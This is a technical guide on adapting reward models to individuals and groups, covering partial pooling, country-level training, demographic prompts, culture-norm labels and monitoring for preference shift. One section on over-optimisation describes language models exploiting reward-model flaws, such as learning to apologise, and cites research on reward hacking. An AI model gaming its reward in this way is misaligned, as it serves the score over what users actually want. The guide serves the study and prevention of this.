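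The benefit of pooling depends on how many ratings a person has given. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the single line, while partial pooling beat it with five or more. With about three ratings, partial pooling was worse than the single line, probably because V is itself an estimate. Partial pooling also made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. Someone with unusual tastes and few ratings is especially at risk because the method pulls that person hardest toward the average.

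None of this changes pairwise accuracy or which response best-of-N sampling selects, because stretching someone's scale keeps the responses in the same order. The exception is a negative slope, which happened for one of 1,394 people. Partial pooling is useful for predicting an actual rating or for a filter with a fixed cut-off.

A developer could change rankings by applying the same idea to the weights on several features, pulling each newcomer's weights toward the population average instead of zero. That would combine PReF's simple fitting with some of the advantage of a learned starting point.

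### Adapting to a whole country

A developer who has labels from many members of a group can use them to train the whole reward model further. Oh and colleagues did this for seven countries in PRISM, using two starting models. They compared plain further training with their own method, SCPO, which uses the starting model's scores to select and weight the training pairs.

SCPO first drops pairs on which the starting model already agrees with the local annotator. It then gives less weight to the strongest disagreements:

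weight = the smaller of 1 and e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β),

where r is the starting model's score. With β = 1, a pair on which the starting model favours the rejected response by 0.85 gets a weight of 0.43, and a pair with a gap of 3 gets 0.05. The assumption is that a small disagreement is more likely to reflect local taste, and a large one is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. This could also suppress a preference that is strong, common locally and rare elsewhere.

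| Average over seven countries | OpenAssistant model | Tülu 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Plain further training | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

Filtering alone does worse than guessing because the model is given only pairs that it originally got wrong. It learns to reverse its old predictions, including the many that were right.

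Much of the benefit of country-level training disappears with Tülu 3, the stronger starting model. Plain further training raised its accuracy by 0.3 points on average, and SCPO's best version added 0.1. In Mexico, where both models started at 51.6%, plain training raised the OpenAssistant model by 9.3 points and Tülu 3 by 0.6. This supports the earlier suspicion that the first gain came largely from adapting to PRISM's prompts and short replies, though Tülu 3 may also have needed different training settings.

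Oh and colleagues also compared the reward models' scores with national survey answers. SCPO raised the average similarity in four countries from 0.83 to 0.90, but they chose countries where SCPO had already done best on PRISM and didn't report results for plain further training.

### Which method to use for how many labels

The cut-offs below are approximate, because no study has compared all of these methods on the same people.

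| Labels available | Default method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 from one person | The pooled model | VRF showed a gain from one label on PRISM, but it needs an encoder trained on many identified annotators |
| 5 to 20 from one person | A few personal weights, pulled toward the population average | Well-chosen pairs can set a small number of weights |
| 5 or more ratings from one person | Partial pooling, if the ratings themselves matter | It improves predicted ratings but not rankings |
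| 20 to 100 from one person | Personal weights with less pull toward the average | Meta Reward Modeling gained 1.3 points with 50 labels on Reddit TL;DR |
| Hundreds or more from many members of a group | Plain further training of the strongest available reward model | SCPO's extra gain over plain training was small and depended on the starting model |

One person provides too few labels to tell whether personalisation worked for them. With ten held-back pairs and 65% accuracy, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points. The developer should compare the personal and pooled models across many newcomers. If the two models disagree on 10% of pairs, measuring the difference in accuracy to within 1 point takes about 3,800 pairs, such as ten from each of 380 people. More pairs are needed if results for the same person tend to be alike. If the gain is too small to matter, the pooled model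 is preferable because it is cheaper to run and doesn't require storing a record of each person's tastes.

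## Predicting a new group's preferences from a description

A company launching a chatbot in a new country may have no labels from people there. It may know only their ages and religions, what they say they value, or which customs they follow. Such a description helps only if a model can connect it to choices or opinions in its training data.

The simplest way to use a description is to put it in the prompt. A developer can also train a reward model to take it as input, have a language model reason about the person's values before each judgment, or use written customs to generate artificial preference labels.

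### Describing the group in the prompt

Elle tried describing 180 groups to the reward models from the survey audit, using three kinds of prompt. One contained a first-person description ("I was born as a female"), one told the model to answer as a member of the group, and one gave a survey question about the group's defining trait with its answer. Most models matched a group's survey answers better with no description, and all three prompts had small effects. With a description, two of the models became more likely to reward stereotyped text, and one became less likely to.

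This isn't surprising for scalar reward models. Their training prompts rarely describe the annotator, so training teaches them little about what such a description implies about preferences. Language models prompted as judges should do better, because they are trained to follow instructions.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 LLM judges on 43,402 human ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. It compared each judge's spread of ratings with that of a real group of annotators, with and without a profile of the group in the prompt. Among the 12 instruction-tuned judges, profiles helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. Larger models gained no more from profiles than smaller ones.

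The average hides that profiles brought the instruction-tuned judges slightly closer to White annotators but moved them away from Black annotators, most of all on offensiveness. The table shows some of the average changes, in points out of 100.

| Rating | Group in the profile | Group's real difference from the average annotator | Change in the judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +5.2 | +8.0 |
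| Offensiveness | White | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| Politeness | Asian | −2.7 | +2.9 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles move judges toward a stereotype. The results for women and for Asian annotators support this. For Black annotators, exaggeration can't be the whole problem, because the profile would bring a judge that started at the average rating closer to their ratings, from 5.2 points too low to 2.8 points too high. The judges probably rated offensiveness too high already, so any increase made their ratings less accurate. On politeness, the judges started about 20 points too low, so raising their ratings usually helped, even when the group's real difference was in the opposite direction.

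These judges rated single texts. The harm to pairwise accuracy could be smaller, because a profile may shift both responses in a pair equally.

The wording of a description also matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on language models' responses. Changing the wording could even reverse the direction of the difference between two groups.

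### Training a model to use descriptions

If prompting fails because a model has never learned what a description implies, training on annotators with known profiles might fix it. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning language models to predict individual annotators' ratings. The models learned to predict the ratings of annotators in the training data, but what they learned about demographic attributes did not carry over to new annotators. Giving the model each annotator's identifier usually worked better than giving it their attributes.

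One likely reason is that a detailed profile can identify an individual annotator. The data Occhipinti and colleagues used has two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education, which makes 144 combinations. Only 237 people rated intimacy, fewer than two per combination on average. A model can therefore memorise what one 35-year-old Asian woman with a graduate degree likes without learning anything about others with the same profile.

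What people say they value might predict their preferences better than who they are. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the two for 1,396 PRISM participants, who had said how important seven qualities were to them before rating any responses. Participants who put more weight on a quality, such as factuality, did not reliably give higher ratings to responses with more of the matching text feature, such as numbers and names, but the text features were poor measures of the qualities. Participants did give relatively higher ratings to language models that other people considered strong on the qualities the participants valued.

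Concrete requests were more informative than stated values. On average, a response one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.6 points higher. This difference was 0.8 points smaller for participants who had asked for shorter responses one standard deviation more often than average. A developer who can ask new users only one or two questions should therefore ask about length or format before asking about values.

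Personal information did little to help predict choices. It raised pairwise accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger pooled model raised it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues used simple models with a dozen text features, so a large reward model might learn more from personal information, but their result matches the small gains from personalisation that other studies found on PRISM.

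### Generating reasons from a person's background

*PALMs*, by Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026), adds a step between the description and the prediction. The method has three stages.

1. A language model reads a person's profile and choice from the Community Alignment dataset, then writes reasons why such a person might have made that choice. The reasons refer to personality, cultural tendencies, personal values, moral intuitions and beliefs about the world.
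2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trains on the chosen responses, and then with DPO on the pairs and their reasons. The loss ignores the words of the reasons, because many explanations would be equally plausible.
3. In use, the model writes its own reasons before predicting which response the person prefers.

On Personalized RewardBench, this approach reached 66.89% accuracy, compared with 64.40% for a strong Skywork reward model and 62.29% for the original Llama model. The first two figures each have a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the lead over Skywork is at best barely statistically significant. Part of the lead could also come from judging general quality better.

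Oddly, a model trained on generic reasons, which did not use the psychological categories, scored only 53.25%, far below the untrained Llama model, although the same training had improved its match with survey answers in all five countries. Dey and colleagues take this result as evidence for the categories, but a fault in how the model handled the new task could also explain it.

On PRISM, the method scored 68.7% for Brazil and 64.2% for India, about five points above Gemini 2.5 Flash for each country. The margin of error on each score is also about five points if each country has about 27 participants, the average for PRISM's smaller samples.

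PALMs also requires labels from each country it models. Dey and colleagues trained a separate model for each country on between 92,000 and 193,000 preference pairs from that country. They did not test a model on a country missing from its training data, so their results don't show how well it would work for a developer who has only a description of the country.

### Turning written customs into labels

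*CRISP*, by Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), comes closer to that case, because no member of the culture has to judge any responses. It starts from about 1,600 written norms covering 19 cultures, including 82 for Mexico. A language model turns each norm into up to three everyday scenarios that make the norm relevant without stating it. A second model tries to answer without seeing the norm, and a third checks whether the scenario gave too few clues or gave the answer away. Faulty scenarios go back for revision.

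Several language models answer each scenario, and GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm, scores the answers from 1 to 5. Higher-scoring answers become the preferred responses in ordinary preference pairs. The reward model trained on these pairs receives the culture and the scenario but not the norm.

In one test scenario, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell present, and the norm is to open it on the spot. CRISP's model gave a higher score to the answer that followed this norm, while general reward models gave a higher score to thanking the colleagues warmly and opening the present later in private. Both answers are polite, so a model that mostly rewards politeness can't identify which one fits the norm.

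The table shows the quality of the response that each reward model picked out of 16.

| Reward model | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| Best general reward model on each test | 3.83 | 56.23 |
| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.23 |

NormCompass is Yuan and colleagues' own test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored both it and the training data. Part of CRISP's lead on NormCompass may therefore come from learning how GPT-5.6 Sol scores. CultureForest, a separate benchmark, is better evidence. Even the best general model did slightly worse than random choice on it.

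Two people who, like the judge, were shown the norm also scored 100 responses, and they agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as well as with each other. Their agreement shows that the judge applies a norm correctly, but it doesn't show whether most people in the culture hold that norm.

To add a culture, a developer would collect its norms, generate scenarios and retrain. Nobody has tested how well this works, since the CultureForest results cover only cultures in CRISP's training data. The method should work best for etiquette and customs, which the native speakers in CARE largely agreed on, and worst for matters of taste.

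### How little demographics say about one person

The main objection to all these methods is that people in the same group differ too much. In Raj's analysis of PRISM, gender explained only 1.8% of the variation in baseline ratings, and age, region, education, political orientation and English fluency had no detectable link to how people used the scale.

People's baselines typically differ from the average by about 10.8 points out of 100. Knowing everyone's gender would reduce this to about 10.7.

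This analysis concerns how people use a rating scale, so it is only indirect evidence about which responses they prefer. *Beyond Demographics*, which failed to predict new annotators' ratings, is more direct evidence, but it also concerns ratings of single texts.

### Why a group average can still be useful

An attribute that says little about one person can still be the right basis for a decision about a whole group. Suppose 57% of people in country A prefer a formal reply to a casual one, compared with 43% in country B, and the countries have equally many users. The share of the variation in choices that country explains is

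0.07² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2%.

Knowing someone's country raises the accuracy of predicting their choice from 50% to 57%, so the prediction is still wrong for 43% of people. But if the company has to pick one default style for a million users in country B, choosing casual over formal gives 140,000 more people the reply they prefer.

The benefit disappears if both groups have the same majority preference. If 70% of people in country A and 60% in country B prefer formal replies, the best default is formal in both. The description then improves the predicted percentages but doesn't change any ranking.

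A model also has to predict a group's average answers correctly, and models do this far better for some groups than for others. On SimBench, a score of 100 means a perfect match with a population's answers, and 0 means no better than guessing. PALMs scored 64.5 on American opinion surveys and −28.2 on Latin American ones.

Even a correct group average can lead to stereotyping. If 57% of people in country B prefer casual replies, best-of-N sampling gives everyone there a casual reply, including the 43% who disagree. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their norms to make assumptions about individuals. A group average is safer as a starting point that a user's own requests or labels can quickly override.

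### Checking a description with a small sample

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* provides a benchmark with questions on cultural knowledge, values, safety and language for ten cultures. If it covers the relevant culture, a developer can use it as a first filter before recruiting anyone and treat a poor score as a reason to stop.

If the model passes, the developer next has, say, 100 people from the new group judge 20 pairs each. The model scores every pair with no description, with the group's description in several wordings, and with a description of a different group. Only pairs where the model's verdict changes affect the comparison. If the correct description changes 200 of the 2,000 verdicts, correcting 120 and making 80 wrong, accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. The margin of error is about 1.4 points if the pairs are independent, and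 wider if results for the same person are alike.

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct description helps | The model knows something about the group | Use the description, with the correction below |
| The wrong description helps just as much | Any description corrects a general error, as with politeness | Correct the error for everyone and drop the description |
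| Some wordings help and others hurt | The model is reacting to phrasing | Don't rely on the description |
| No description helps | The model knows nothing useful about the group, or the groups want the same things | Use the pooled model |

The same sample can correct exaggeration. For each pair, the developer calculates

corrected score gap = gap without the description + k · (gap with it − gap without it),

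and chooses the k between 0 and 1 that best predicts half of the people's choices, then tests it on the other half. If the gap is 0.4 without the description and −0.8 with it, a k of 0.25 gives 0.1, so the description weakens the original preference without reversing it. A k near 0 means that the description adds nothing.

The developer can also use these labels to adapt the reward model directly, so the description is worth keeping only if it improves on a model adapted to the same half of the sample.

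## Detecting shift in use and deciding when to relabel

A reward model that works for a new group in testing can become less accurate after release. New users arrive, existing users' tastes change, and a language model trained on the reward model's scores produces text less and less like the text annotators compared. A developer can detect unfamiliar text automatically, but needs new labels to detect a change in what users prefer.

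### How training on the scores changes the responses

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. If only 1% of test responses contain an apology, the error hardly affects test accuracy. But a language model trained on the scores learns to apologise, and once 20% of its responses contain apologies, the error affects 20 times the share of responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a ratio of this kind to limit how much an error on the training text can grow.

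The result can be over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality people would see levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of annotators. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against those, and scored the results with the gold model. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score rose by

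d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at d = 2, or about 148 responses. Sampling 16 responses gives 90% of that gain, and sampling more than 148 makes the chosen response worse. With reinforcement learning, the gain also rose and then fell, and a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

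The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still finds this pattern across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better in validation, but often lose that advantage once a language model trains against them.

More preference data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that is roughly proportional to

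√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL the developer allows. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and the predicted dependence on M fitted the peak gains closely. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. By their rule, ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3. In both studies the gold model's preferences stayed fixed, so a change in real users would come on top of these losses.

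### An early test with translated text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested how a reward model behaves on unfamiliar text and whether its scores can be used to detect such text. They took a small OpenAssistant model trained on English summaries and machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

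Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If the model is 80% sure about 100 pairs and right on 65 of them, the gap for those pairs is 15 points. The last column gives the detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random translated pair as less familiar than a random English one. Guessing would give 50%.

| What they translated | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detector's AUROC |
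|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5 points | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8 points | 63.1% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0 points | 72.8% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 points | 77.1% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the reward model more than unfamiliar prompts did. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence collapsed too, and the model was better calibrated than on ordinary text. There may be no right answer when the text is scrambled, but the result suggests that a reward model's confidence is more misleading on slightly unfamiliar text than on obvious nonsense.

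Their detector was the energy score,

−ln(e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))),

which is high when both responses score low. Scores of 1.25 and 0.40 give −1.61, while scores of −1.25 and −2.10 give 0.89, although the predicted preference is the same. Two bad responses to a familiar prompt would also look unfamiliar by this measure, which may be one reason it worked only moderately well. A threshold that classified 95% of one kind of pair correctly misclassified 60% to 72% of the other kind.

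### Distance and disagreement

A more direct approach compares a response's features with those in the training data. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, one of which uses nearly the same formula that PReF uses to choose questions for newcomers. A response gets high uncertainty if it is strong in features that rarely differed within training pairs. Suppose 400 training pairs differ by one unit of length but only four differ by one unit of formality. With the formula's β set to 1, a response with one unit of length and no formality gets an uncertainty of 0.05, while a response with one unit of formality and no length gets 0.45.

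The most common alternative is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained from different random starts or on different parts of the data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that their scores differed substantially, by more than a constant offset. Where the models disagree, the training data probably wasn't enough to determine the score.

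In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues tested whether disagreement within an ensemble can reveal its errors, using five preference models and an AI judge in place of people. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of pairs in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4% in the tenth with the most. Disagreement is therefore a useful signal, but its AUROC for finding errors was only 0.67. The tenth with the most disagreement contained about one in six of all the errors, and the models can also agree on a wrong answer.

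None of the four methods in *RewardUQ* was consistently best. The size and type of the starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when that model was already a reward model. The tests used public benchmarks, so they don't show how well the methods would detect problems with a new population.

A low-confidence prediction, such as 50%, may come from unfamiliar text or from users who really are split. More labels resolve only the first kind of uncertainty. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, deal with disagreement among users by choosing responses that score well on average without dividing people. They also show that the error in a response's estimated average grows with the spread of its ratings. If the spread doubles, the developer needs about four times as many labels for the same precision.

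### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction puts a range around each of a model's predictions, with a guarantee of how often the ranges will contain the true value. The developer measures the model's errors on labelled data set aside for calibration, then makes the ranges wide enough to contain, say, 90% of the true values. The guarantee extends to new data only if they are exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that reordering the combined data would not change their joint distribution.

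In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to predict a range for each response's rating, then measured its error on the half of the test responses where its predictions were most certain. On HelpSteer, the average squared error was 0.387, compared with 0.396 for the best rival method, 0.433 for an ensemble, and 0.611 for an ordinary model on a random half. The test responses came from the same datasets as the calibration data, and the researchers acknowledge that severe shift could make the method less reliable.

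Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to preference pairs in *LatentCP-DPO*. They find the score gaps compatible with a set of calibration labels, then train a language model for the worst case among them. The model's pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO. The guarantee again requires exchangeable data.

*C-GRPO* (2026) tests what happens when the questions change. A model calibrated on school mathematics kept its success rate above the theoretical minimum even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. This is encouraging for prompt shift. But the right answers to these questions don't depend on who reads them, so the test doesn't show whether the result would hold for users with different tastes.

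### Changes that leave the text familiar

All these signals depend on prompts, responses and old labels. If new people dislike familiar text, none of the signals changes.

Suppose a writing assistant has the two groups of users from the earlier example, and a price cut brings in enough people from group 2 to reverse the groups' proportions. The new users make the same requests and see the same responses, but the detailed answer's share of choices falls from 70% to 40%. Every model in an ensemble still predicts about 70%. A conformal method calibrated to be right 70% of the time still predicts the detailed answer, but is now right only 40% of the time.

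A criterion shift can be just as hard to detect. Suppose 70% of a health chatbot's users prefer a short, confident answer to a cautious one with sources. After news reports that a chatbot confidently gave a wrong dose, only 45% of them do. The questions and answers haven't changed, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar text would miss the shift.

Datasets collected only once reveal little about how fast preferences drift. Some PRISM participants returned after two years, but they judged newly tuned language models, so a change in their choices could have come from the new responses rather than from a change in their preferences. Developers therefore have to measure drift among their own users.

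Developers can detect shift by keeping a fixed set of anchor pairs and having a new random sample of users judge them every month. The text of these pairs and the reward model's scores on them never change, so a lasting change in the model's accuracy must come from people or from the conditions in which they judge. To tell population shift from criterion shift, the developer also asks some earlier participants to judge the same pairs again. If their choices are stable but the new sample's are different, the population has changed. If their own choices have changed by more than people's normal inconsistency, the criterion has changed.

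### A monthly sample of current users

Automatic signals take little enough effort to record every day. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, recommends tracking KL, accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and responses with extreme scores during training. A monthly sample of labels covers what these signals miss.

Suppose that each month the developer invites current users at random until 100 have each judged 10 recent pairs and 5 of 50 anchor pairs. At $1 per comparison, this costs $1,500 a month. Thumbs-up clicks can't replace these judgments, because the users who click are not a random sample. The current language model should write the responses in the recent pairs, because a fixed test set can't always reveal errors that appear only after training, as Lamparth and colleagues proved for bias corrections.

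The 1,000 recent pairs are worth about 690 independent ones if the intra-annotator correlation is 0.05. If the reward model's accuracy at release was 65%, the standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 690) = 1.8 percentage points.

The table shows three possible thresholds, set at 2, 2.5 and 3 standard errors below 65%.

| Alarm if accuracy falls by | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a 3-point drop in a month | Chance of catching a 5-point drop in a month |
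|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 points | 2.3% | 24% | 37% | 77% |
| 4.5 points | 0.6% | 7% | 20% | 60% |
| 5.4 points | 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 40% |

A good compromise is to use the 3.6-point threshold, draw a second sample after an alarm, and act only if that sample also crosses the threshold. The chance of a false alarm on both samples is about 0.6% a year. A real 5-point drop still triggers both alarms in the first month about 59% of the time, almost as often as it triggers an alarm with the single 4.5-point threshold.

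These figures assume the true accuracy at release is known. If the release test overestimated it by 1.5 points, which is quite possible with 100 people and 20 pairs each, the yearly false-alarm rate at the 4.5-point threshold rises from 7% to over 40%. Combining the release test with the first few monthly samples gives a better baseline, as long as accuracy was stable over that period. Checking many groups separately also raises the false-alarm rate. With ten groups, each with its own threshold of 2.5 standard errors, each month has about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm.

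The same labels also show whether the model is calibrated. If the model gives the responses it scores higher an average probability of 70% and users choose them 60% of the time, it is overconfident. This can happen without any fall in accuracy if the model was overconfident from the start.

### Recalibrate, adapt, retrain or decline to score

| Finding | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is stable, but predicted percentages are wrong | Poor calibration | Recalibrate |
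| Accuracy falls on recent pairs but not on anchor pairs | New prompts or responses | Retrain with labels on the new text |
| New users choose differently on anchor pairs, but returning users don't | Population shift | Reweight the old labels if they record each group, or adapt with labels from new users |
| Returning users change their choices on anchor pairs | Criterion shift | Collect new labels, and give old ones less weight or drop them |
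| Errors are concentrated where uncertainty is high | Gaps in the training data | Decline to score those cases until there are labels for them |

Recalibration takes the least work. If a reward model predicts preferences with 70% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, its score gap is 0.85 when it should be 0.41, so multiplying every gap by 0.48 would correct the error. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that recalibration largely removed the overconfidence of reward models that score steps of mathematical reasoning. But recalibration doesn't change rankings, so it doesn't help best-of-N sampling.

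Retraining doesn't always require new human labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that keeps updating the reward model on the language model's latest responses, using a self-supervised signal. This might help the reward model keep up with new text, but it can't show whether users' preferences have changed.

A reward model that declines to score needs a fallback, such as the language model's default response or a human reviewer. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) proposes a stronger AI judge. The judge may be more accurate on unfamiliar text, but its judgments won't necessarily match what current users want. Declining to score also helps less when the uncertainty signal is weak. In the experiment by Formenti and colleagues, leaving out the 10% of pairs with the most disagreement would raise accuracy on the rest from 75.7% to 77.5%.

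In reinforcement learning, a developer can reduce the influence of uncertain scores instead of discarding them. Pan and colleagues multiply each response's influence on training by

signal variance / (signal variance + the response's noise variance).

With a signal variance of 4, a response keeps 80% of its influence if its noise variance is 1, and 20% if its noise variance is 16. The paper leaves a fuller test of this step in actual training to future work.

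Developers should also check whose requests the reward model leaves unscored. If it leaves 5% of requests unscored overall but 30% of those from one group, that group gets the fallback far more often than others, and average accuracy on the scored requests will not show this. That group's unscored requests are then the best ones to label next.
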